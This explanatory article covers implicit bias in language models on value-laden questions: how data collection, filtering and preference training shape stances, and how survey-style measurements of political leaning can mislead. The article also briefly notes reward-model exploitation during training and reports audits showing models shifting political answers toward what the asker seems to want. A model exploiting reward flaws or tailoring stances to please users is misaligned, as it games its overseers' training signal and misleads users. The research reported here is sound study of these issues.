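# Implicit bias in language model training data and learning algorithms, and its effect on answers to value-laden questions

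## What does it mean for a language model to have an implicit bias on a question of values?

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Language models run chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which people ask about politics, morality, religion and culture. The models learn first from text written by only some people, and then from judgments of their answers by a small number of people or by other models. An implicit bias is a systematic tilt in a model's answers that nobody stated as a goal and that comes from its data or training method. If a developer instructs a model to praise one political party, the resulting bias is explicit.

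### Value-laden and factual questions

A value-laden question calls for a judgment of what is good, right or preferable, and facts alone do not settle it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a model's positions change during training, contrasts two questions about immigration. The first, "What is the current immigration rate?", is factual, and an official statistic answers it. The second, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", is value-laden. Two people who know the same statistics can answer it differently because they give different weight to wages, the needs of refugees or the continuity of a national culture. A model that answers "no" to the second question has therefore taken a side, which is different from getting a fact wrong.

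Many real questions mix the two kinds. Whether nuclear power is too dangerous depends both on accident figures and on how much risk a person finds acceptable.

A stance is the position that a single answer or document takes on an issue. Bhatia and colleagues sort stances into support, neutral and oppose. A leaning is a consistent direction in a model's stances across many questions. One answer cannot establish a leaning, because models generate text partly by chance and can answer the same question differently each time. Bhatia and colleagues therefore collect five answers to each question and average the stances over fifty questions on a topic.

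### How developers make an assistant

A language model learns from a collection of text called the training corpus. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public webpages, forums and blogs, material from partner organisations, text supplied by users, human trainers and researchers, and a growing amount of synthetic data, which is text written by a model. The company filters out hate speech, adult content and spam, and it does not intentionally collect text from behind paywalls. None of these rules concerns political opinion, but they affect whose writing the model learns from. For example, a free blog post can enter the corpus from the open web, but a paywalled newspaper column needs another route, such as an agreement with the publisher.

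Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. The training program compares each guess with the word that came next in the text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that word more probable. After a very large number of adjustments, the model assigns a high probability to "right" and some probability to "around" and "back". The same procedure applies to a sentence that begins "The death penalty is", where the probable endings depend on who wrote the training text.

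A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text, and it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur on the web. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on large and diverse datasets, then underwent substantial post-training to make it an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution, a document in which the company sets out how the model should act. When a developer publishes such a document, a bias toward the values in it is no longer implicit, but a bias on a tax or land dispute that the document never mentions still is.

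Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers by making them more probable. This is in effect next-word prediction again, on much less text, chosen more deliberately. If the example answers about immigration mostly favor it, the model can pick up that stance along with their polite tone and tidy format.

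Developers also train language models on preference data, records of which of two or more answers a rater preferred. A rater is a person or model that judges answers for use in training. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), which a newer version has replaced, describes human reviewers who evaluated several answers to the same request for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. These criteria do not include agreement with the reviewer, but a reviewer who compares two answers about gun control may find the one closer to their own views more helpful.

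People cannot rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers often train a reward model on the preference data to score answers automatically. In the usual design, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a large difference means near certainty. Because each answer gets a single score, if older and younger raters disagree about an answer, the score blends their views and doesn't show how the two groups differed.

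Preference optimization is the part of post-training that makes preferred answers more likely. Three methods recur in the research on bias. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that training started with. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses recorded pairs of answers instead of a separate reward model, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to each question and makes those that score above the rest of their group more likely. *GRPO-RM* (2025) notes that developers used GRPO for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

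The scores in GRPO can come from automatic checks instead of a reward model. According to *Integrating Performance Tools in Model Reasoning for GPU Kernel Optimization* (2025), developers have turned to these checks because a model in training can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws. The checks suit a mathematics problem with a known solution, but the question of whether to stop immigration has no established answer to check against. If training rewards one answer to that question over another, the reward depends on somebody's judgment or on a rule that somebody wrote.

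### Three senses of implicit bias

The term "implicit bias" comes from psychology, and its meaning shifts when researchers apply it to software. In *Varieties of Bias* (2024), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson compares three evaluators that each reject a student named Mary from a different graduate program in mathematics. The first has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. The second professes equality but thinks Mary seems less suitable, without ever putting the reasons into words. The third is MatGPT, software that learned from records of past students, in which most of those who went on to successful careers were men.

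In people, implicit bias refers to associations, such as a link between men and careers, that can influence conduct even when the person sincerely rejects the stereotype. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) describes the best-known instrument, the Implicit Association Test, which times how fast people sort words and pictures into paired categories. Someone who sorts faster when "male" shares a key with "career" than when "female" does shows the association without stating it. Scores on such tests correlate only weakly with what people report about themselves, at about 0.2 to 0.25. Researchers still dispute whether people are unaware of these associations and how well the tests predict behavior.

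MatGPT has the kind of implicit bias most often discussed in writing about machines, a tilt inherited from data that nobody chose for its opinions. Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias*, describes programs that pick up social patterns from their training data that programmers made no effort to put there. For language models, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace the idea to Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who showed in 2017 that word associations learned from text reproduce gender and racial stereotypes. Bladon and Bent credit Bender and colleagues (2021) with extending the idea to large language models and to the cultural and ideological biases of their training data.

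A learning method can introduce bias even when the data represent everyone fairly. Some prominent AI researchers have doubted this. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, who wrote in 2020 that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Stinson answers with a case from 2020, when school boards around Toronto filled online classes in alphabetical order. Hiring ran late, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had no teachers yet. Students whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks. The harm came from using alphabetical order to allocate a scarce resource, since the list of names contained no mistakes.

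Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a comparable result for RLHF and DPO. Suppose 80% of a population prefers one answer and 20% another, the raters are a perfect sample of that population, and the model initially gives both answers the same probability. The raters favor the majority answer by 4 to 1. At the optimum of the training objective, the model favors it by 4^(1/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about a million to one. The model then almost never gives the minority's answer, even though the sample was fair and no rater wanted that answer gone. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the figure shows the direction in which training pushes a model but doesn't measure any actual assistant.

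How to remove a tilt depends on its source. A more balanced corpus should weaken a tilt that the model inherited from unbalanced text. Recruiting more representative raters would not change the million-to-one result. Neither kind of tilt requires a model to have the hidden attitudes that psychologists look for in people, so the human tests and the disputes about them do not automatically apply to models.

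### The standard of comparison

In a neutral sense of the word, every language model has a bias. On the functional account that Johnson defends, a bias is whatever guides a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, people see a shaded disc as a bump or a hollow because human vision works as if light comes from above. A language model likewise has to favor some continuations over others to predict text. Complaints about political or moral bias need more than this neutral sense. On the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account, bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. *Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the examples of a coin that departs from even odds and a referee who departs from impartiality. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) applies this idea to language models, defining their bias as a systematic deviation from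 a reference distribution of appropriate responses.

Whether an answer counts as biased then depends on the reference it is compared with. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) uses a country's actual voting record as the unbiased answer in one test and a neutral headline in another. But no voting record can establish whether immigration should stop, so researchers who study value-laden questions often compare the model's answers with the opinions of a group of people, called a reference population.

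The adults of one country are the most convenient comparison group, because pollsters already survey them. An assistant with users on every continent might more reasonably be judged against the opinions of the world's population, of which Americans make up about 4%. A third possibility is people who write online. They aren't representative of any society, but they wrote much of the corpus, so comparing a model with them shows whether training has passed on the views in the text or amplified some of them beyond their share of the data.

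Two further standards don't depend on the views of any population. One is equal treatment of both sides, regardless of how many people hold each view. Anthropic tests for something close to this with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. The requests in each pair are for the same thing from opposite perspectives, and the test measures whether the answers are similar in depth and quality. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% without added instructions. The other standard is the best-supported facts. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal of keeping ChatGPT "objective by default". *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two encyclopedias, uses Wikipedia's more detailed rule, which is to present significant views in proportion, keep facts apart from opinions, and not inflate fringe positions.

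The following example, including its poll shares, is invented to show how much the verdicts can differ. Suppose a model answers yes 70 of the 100 times it is asked whether cities should ban private cars from their centers.

| Standard | Share answering yes | The model's 70% by this standard |
|---|---|---|
| Adults of the user's country | 40% | 30 points too favorable |
| World population | 55% | 15 points too favorable |
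| People who write online | 70% | No bias |
| Even split between sides | 50% | 20 points too favorable |
| Best-supported facts | None | Depends on whether the answers report the evidence correctly |

The last row has no percentage because studies of air quality and shop revenue can inform the decision but cannot determine how much clean air is worth compared with a convenient drive. Retraining the model until it answers yes 40 times would meet the national standard but put it 30 points below the people who write online. Aiming for the middle does not avoid the problem either. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that moderate views are themselves a political position, and that giving opposing views equal space can lend a weak one more credibility than it deserves.

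A model can agree with a poll and still be unfair. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) draws on a distinction by Danks and London between statistical bias, in which data misrepresent a population, and moral bias, a departure from principles such as equity. If most adults in a country held a prejudice against a minority, a model that repeated it at exactly the polled rate would be morally biased but not statistically biased. People disagree about which standard should apply, but the claim that a model is biased has no definite meaning unless the standard is specified.

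## How is a model's leaning measured, and when can the measurement be trusted?

To compare a model with a reference population, researchers first have to turn the model's text into numbers. They usually quiz it, measure the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, have a person or another model score its free-text answers, or give it realistic writing tasks. The same model's measured leaning can differ from one method to another.

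### The main instruments

Many researchers have given language models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates between −10 and 10, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The weights are secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and inferred the weights from the scores. They found that 43 statements affect the social coordinate but only 18 affect the economic one. Switching the answer to one of those 18 from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, so a few unstable answers can noticeably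 change a model's economic score.

Other questionnaires come with human answers for comparison. Voting advice applications are websites that match voters with parties before an election. They record each party's position, and researchers count how often a model gives the same answer as the party. Opinion polls, such as those in the American collection OpinionQA, let researchers compare a model's answers with the public's.

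A researcher can also use the probabilities the model assigns to each option instead of its written answer. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the standard procedure. The prompt contains the question, the options labeled A, B and so on, and the word "Answer:". The researcher takes the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, keeps only those for the option letters, and rescales them to add up to one.

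Suppose A means support and B means oppose, and the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.15, with the rest going to other text. Rescaled to sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.80 for support and 0.20 for opposition. The odds of support are 0.80 divided by 0.20, or 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 1.39 gives back the odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. Odds of 4 to 1 against support give −1.39, so equally strong leanings in opposite directions get scores of equal size.

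Probabilities can reveal differences that a single written answer hides. If "A" stands for support, a model that gives it a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% may both print "A". However, developers don't always disclose the probabilities. For OpenAI's models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see them for only the five most likely next pieces of text. The most likely letter also sometimes differs from the position in the model's full written answer.

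Free-text answers avoid that mismatch, but they need scoring. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, had GPT-4 classify each answer as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Their writing tasks asked the model being tested to give its opinion of a Political Compass statement in a blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast. IssueBench, a later collection of prompts, also tests models through writing requests. These tasks are closer to ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot to fill in a survey.

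### How the form of a question changes the answer

Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to force a choice among the four options. When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to choose, four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only one valid answer in total. Of the ten models tested, a version of Mistral 7B gave valid answers most often, but still only about three quarters of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six were refusals.

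Some researchers defend forced choice as a way to bring out a model's underlying biases. If it does, the forced answers should resemble what the model writes when it has more room. Röttger and colleagues checked this with GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. On 19 of the quiz's 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in the writing tasks. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements moved the model to the right. Because no statement changed from disagreement to agreement, some of that movement may come from a general readiness to disagree in essays, combined with how the quiz words its statements. The writing prompts also demanded a clear stance, so the results don't show what the models would have written without that pressure.

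Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement moved its coordinates from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 statements and Mistral on 14. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording, so the direction of their leaning was much more reliable than its size.

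The order and labels of the options can also produce an apparent opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau questionnaire. They shuffled which answer carried the letter A and measured how far each model's probability of choosing A was from an even share. All the models had a substantial bias of this kind, strongest in the small ones. When the researchers averaged over the possible orders, base models gave every option about the same probability, whatever the question. Further training produced more varied answers, but even GPT-4, whose answers were closest to the census data, was closer to that data than to uniform guessing on only six of the 25 questions.

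These questions concern matters such as sex, health insurance and income, which a model does not have, so answers close to guessing are not surprising. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related problem in opinion surveys, where a model that guesses looks most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided. For example, if one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another 90 to 10, a model that answers at random will seem to represent the first group better. Earlier research had found that base models best matched Americans who were lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. Those groups had the most evenly divided answers in the surveys used.

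A model that tends to agree with statements can also appear to have a political leaning. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) collected 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. For each statement, they wrote three paraphrases, a negation, and an opposite that avoided words like "not". A respondent with a settled view should give the same answer to the original and its paraphrases, and the reverse answer to the negation and the opposite. The researchers measured agreement between answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and −1 for complete reversal.

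| Respondent | Paraphrases (ideal: 1) | Negations (ideal: −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 |

Llama 2 70B matched the students on paraphrases but fell well short of them on negations, a weakness that testing only paraphrases would not have revealed. This weakness matters for political scores because left-wing and centrist parties agreed with the original statements more often than right-wing parties did, so a model that agreed with everything would have looked left of center. To rule this out, Ceron and colleagues analyzed the models' agreements and disagreements separately, and the models still matched left-wing parties best in both sets.

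The average leaning was to the left, but it was a poor guide to the models' positions on particular issues. The larger models favored environmental protection and a bigger welfare state, but they also supported law-and-order policies more typical of the right. They took no clear position on migration.

### Why surveys fail on base models

A survey works only if the model can follow its format, which base models often cannot. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) tested more than thirty models on questions from the European Values Study, using professional survey translations in eight languages. Each question had five answers, which can be ordered in 120 ways. Combining these orders with the eight languages, three ways of ending the prompt and two types of option label gave 5,760 versions of every question, all with the same meaning.

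The researchers then recorded how often a model gave its own most common answer. Random guessing would score about 20%. On the ten questions put to every model, Llama 3.1 70B scored 63% after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, and 28% as a base model. The order of the options predicted the base model's answer far better than the language did. Some base models scored higher, up to 40% for Qwen2.5 72B. Ceron and colleagues had also tried base models and obtained no reliable answers.

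This makes it harder to tell whether post-training created a leaning. If a base model scores near the center of a quiz and its assistant version scores on the left, post-training may have shifted the model's political leaning, or it may simply have taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions. Comparing the two models requires another measure, such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) applies perplexity to both kinds of model.

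Even the steadier assistants in Labat and colleagues' study were consistent only on some questions. In every language, they rejected the claim that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Their answers varied much more on whether work should come before leisure and whether having children is a duty to society. Averaging reliability over a whole questionnaire can hide this difference.

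### Whether newer models still have these faults

Newer models are steadier in some respects. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models change their answers under pressure from users, sampled 33 answers per question, 12 of them with the options reversed. In 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were identical. Most order effects were small, but in one yes-or-no format, the order shifted GPT-5 mini's answers by 23.3 percentage points toward the option listed last.

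The direction of the leaning has also been consistent across tests. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites this consistency as a reason to keep using the Political Compass, but acknowledges that fixed options leave out much of what a model might say. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and all six leaned left on the Political Compass and on two sets of Pew Research Center questions.

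Törnberg and Schimmel then added a sentence telling the model who was asking. They used the 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most and counted how often the model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers.

| What the prompt says about the asker | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the first row |
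| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the usual left-leaning score is partly sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user. When they asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the one typical of Democrats 75% of the time. This is some evidence of sycophancy, but the models could also have been giving their own most likely answer. The shift to the right was much larger than the shift to the left, partly because a score that starts at 75% has more room to fall than to rise. Despite both objections, the main problem for a standard audit remains, because one sentence about the user was enough to reverse the result.

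Wording and format still affect the measured leaning of recent open models. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families with 300 combinations of phrasing, language, option order and other features. Most leaned left-libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected their coordinates. In a separate test in English, letting a model write out its reasoning before choosing an option also changed the result systematically.

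The language of a prompt may affect political answers more than the choice of model does. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), prompt language accounts for five times as much of the structured variation in these answers as the model does. Such differences are hard to interpret because, as *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, training data in different languages differ in amount and political vocabulary, so the same score need not mean the same thing in French as in English.

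### How well the remedies work

The most common remedy is to use many paraphrases. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) averages each opinion over every version of a statement and every prompt template. This prevents one odd phrasing from deciding the result, but averaging can also hide contradictions. Ceron and colleagues instead discarded any statement on which a model failed one of their tests. For most models, the remaining answers varied less between templates. However, a small model may have too few statements left to support any conclusion about a given issue.

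Reversing the options is an easy way to correct for order effects. In the earlier example, the model favored support by 4 to 1 when support came first. Suppose it is evenly split when support comes second. The log-odds are then 1.39 and 0, and their average of about 0.69 converts to odds of 2 to 1, a better estimate of the preference than either order gives alone. The correction can be large. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore reversed it in half of the samples.

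When the order of the answer options is balanced, a model that always picks the first option, or guesses, ends up at the exact center of the Political Compass because its answers cancel out. Debevc and colleagues therefore warn against calling such a model a centrist. Comparing individual answers helps to tell it from a model with moderate views, which should give the same answers when the order changes.

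Researchers can detect a model's habit of agreeing by giving it pairs of statements with opposite meanings. If a model accepts both "taxes on the rich are too high" and "taxes on the rich are too low", its answers are not evidence of its view of taxes, and they cancel out if the researcher scores them in opposite directions. Anthropic applies a similar idea to longer answers by pairing requests from opposite political perspectives. Pairs are less informative when a model handles negation badly, because it may contradict itself after misreading a statement.

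Repeated sampling shows whether an answer was a matter of chance. Ceron and colleagues drew 30 answers to each prompt and required a clear majority, roughly 22 of the 30 under their rule. But a stable answer doesn't necessarily reflect a considered preference, because a model can favor one option very consistently even when it has no reason to prefer it. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to choose at random among equivalent options, 50 times per question. On an index from 0 (the same choice every time) to 1 (perfectly even choices), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 on the English text questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.60.

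People need to check the scoring of free-text answers. Two researchers on Röttger and colleagues' team labeled 200 answers by hand and disagreed on only five. GPT-4 matched the final labels for 99% of one model's answers and 100% of the other's. This suggests that GPT-4 can score clear stances reliably, but 158 of the 200 answers were labeled as disagreeing with the test statement and only ten as "neither". The check therefore provides little evidence of how well GPT-4 would score balanced answers, which many assistants give when they aren't forced to choose.

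### Checks for a claim that a model leans one way

- The test should resemble the use that the claim is about. A forced quiz answer is weak evidence about how a model writes an essay.
- The direction of the result should survive several paraphrases and a reversed option order, and the researchers should report the spread as well as the average.
- Negated or opposite statements should show that the model is responding to the content and not merely agreeing.
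- The researchers should sample each prompt repeatedly and report how many answers were neutral, refused or unusable. Dropping these can make a mostly neutral model look partisan.
- If a model scored the answers, people should have checked a sample that includes balanced and ambiguous ones.
- The claim should specify the language and anything the prompt revealed about the user, ideally with results for users of different politics.
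- A comparison with a human group should include random guessing as a baseline. If guessing matches the group equally well, the similarity is not evidence of shared opinions.
- The conclusion should name the model version and the issues tested, since a leaning on the environment does not establish one on migration.

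## Whose writing and whose judgments go into the training data?

An opinion reaches a language model only if someone publishes it online, a crawler copies the page, and the page gets through the developer's filters. Later, a much smaller group of people, or another model, judges the answers the model writes. Every step leaves out some people's views, usually without anyone having decided to exclude them.

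### Who writes online, and in which languages

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an active minority of users produces most of the web's content, and people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries make up a larger share of that minority than of the world's population.

Developers have also relied heavily on a few sources. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviewed who writes them. Wikipedia has more male than female editors, and few from rural areas. For GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI collected the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29, while 43% identified as liberal and 19% as conservative. In an open copy of that collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75%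 of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most.

The imbalance between countries is even larger. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a widely used English corpus that Google researchers built from a 2019 copy of the web. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages in their sample. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is only a rough guide to where a page was written, since a Nigerian business may rent a server in Virginia, but such cases are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

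English also dominates the web as a whole. Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, reports that a little under half of the pages it collects are in English, while well under 1% are in Hindi, which has several hundred million speakers. The kind of publisher also differs between languages. For example, part of the Chinese text comes from state-coordinated media.

Some groups' writing is scarce even within American English. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Their classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in most of the corpora, and in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, which is strictly filtered. Much of what it found was not ordinary speech by Black Americans. At least 12% of the documents it picked out of C4 overlapped with hip hop lyrics. Three annotators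 who speak the variety judged that 51% of the C4 texts with its features were probably not written by native speakers. Some of those texts came from corporate social media accounts imitating the style, so a model can learn how a group supposedly talks from people outside it.

### What crawlers can copy

Common Crawl regularly copies a large part of the public web, and most developers' corpora overlap with its archive. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Few publishers used it against AI companies before 2023, when many began to. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) estimated that within a year these files had put fully off limits about 5% of the text in C4, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025 the network company Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began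 to block AI crawlers by default for new customers.

In January 2024, Wired magazine reported a survey by the company Originality AI in which almost nine in ten leading American news sites blocked AI crawlers, but none of the leading right-wing outlets did. The net effect on the political balance of a new corpus is unclear. Blocking alone would shift recent news text to the right, but a block does not remove pages that a developer copied earlier, and companies such as OpenAI have signed licensing agreements with publishers.

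### What the early filters removed

Raw web text contains spam, menus, pornography and computer code, so developers filter it. C4's creators discarded every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the discarded pages by subject and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The filter removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labeled African American English and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned.

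The list was also most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Among the removed pages that Dodge and colleagues read, 22% of those about lesbians and 36% of those about gay men were neither sexual nor offensive. Some of these discussed legislation on same-sex marriage, so the list had removed part of a moral and political debate because of its vocabulary.

OpenAI filtered the training data for GPT-3, released in 2020, with a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages. It scored new text by how closely it resembled the first group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher.

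Each factor had a modest effect. A school's average score rose by one percentage point with each doubling of local home values, and by the same amount with each 14-point increase in the urban share of the population. By these estimates, a school in a fully urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost four times as much, would score about 11 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20% of adults have degrees. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

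Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those using "I" or "you" scored five points lower. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news outlets, so a high score did not reflect accuracy. A personal account of losing a job could score lower than an inaccurate news report about unemployment.

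In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of test to 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. They compared ten filters, including several that check whether a page is in English. When they set their version of the GPT-3 filter to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. When they set it to keep only the top tenth, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages.

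One language check was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. It mistook foreign names for foreign text, though many of the pages really were bilingual. Under another check, 32% of pages by self-described Christians scored in the top tenth. This test of English wasn't designed to select for religion, but sermons and personal blogs contain more continuous prose than product catalogs.

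### What current filters remove

Developers now often use a language model to judge the quality of training text. To build FineWeb-Edu, researchers at Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and ran it over a huge collection of pages. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, a corpus filtered by a different classifier that retains more conversational text. Models trained on this mixture did well on tests of both school knowledge and common sense. Developers choose filters by such test scores, which do not measure whose opinions remain in the data.

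Filters that select "educational" web pages partly reward writing that reads like an encyclopedia. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and across the three filters they tested, 5% to 7% of pages moved from rejection to acceptance. Part of the bias comes from Llama, the model that supplied the ratings. On 100 pages chosen because rewriting had changed their scores a lot, human annotators gave ratings 0.77 points lower than Llama's.

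Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web texts classified as African American Language and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave lower scores to the African American Language texts. However, the classifier used to sort the texts was developed for tweets and makes mistakes on web pages. In C4, annotators found features of African American Language in less than a third of the texts that the classifier had labeled most confidently, and many of the others were lists of artists' names and search terms. Some of the lower scores may therefore reflect junk text rather than dialect.

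Word lists are still in use. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared the C4 list with three other harm filters. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Because these percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they do not show how much of all web text about transgender people the list removes. Two linguistics students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, but two readers are weak evidence of what the public would keep.

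The choice of filter also affects how many mentions of named entities, such as people and places, are removed. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), the word list removed between 1% and 4.2% of these mentions, while filters that compare documents with a reference collection removed between 11.2% and 44.6%. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that filters of the second kind work mainly by discarding the worst text, so what remains doesn't necessarily resemble the reference collection. It also found that one of them had learned to favor short documents.

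Quality criteria developed for English are now used to select training text in other languages. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, translated about five million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text, and kept the top 10% of documents in each language. Models trained on the selected documents did no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. This suggests that the filtering preserves facts about local customs and history, but a model can learn a country's customs well even if most of its training text comes from one section of the public.

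### How much of the text is political, and which way it leans

These studies show that filters change the dialects, topics and social backgrounds in a corpus, but they provide less evidence about political opinion. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It examines the data behind three open models: OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI; Falcon 2, trained on the RefinedWeb corpus; and Pythia, trained on the Pile corpus. Only OLMo 3 has published data for every stage of training.

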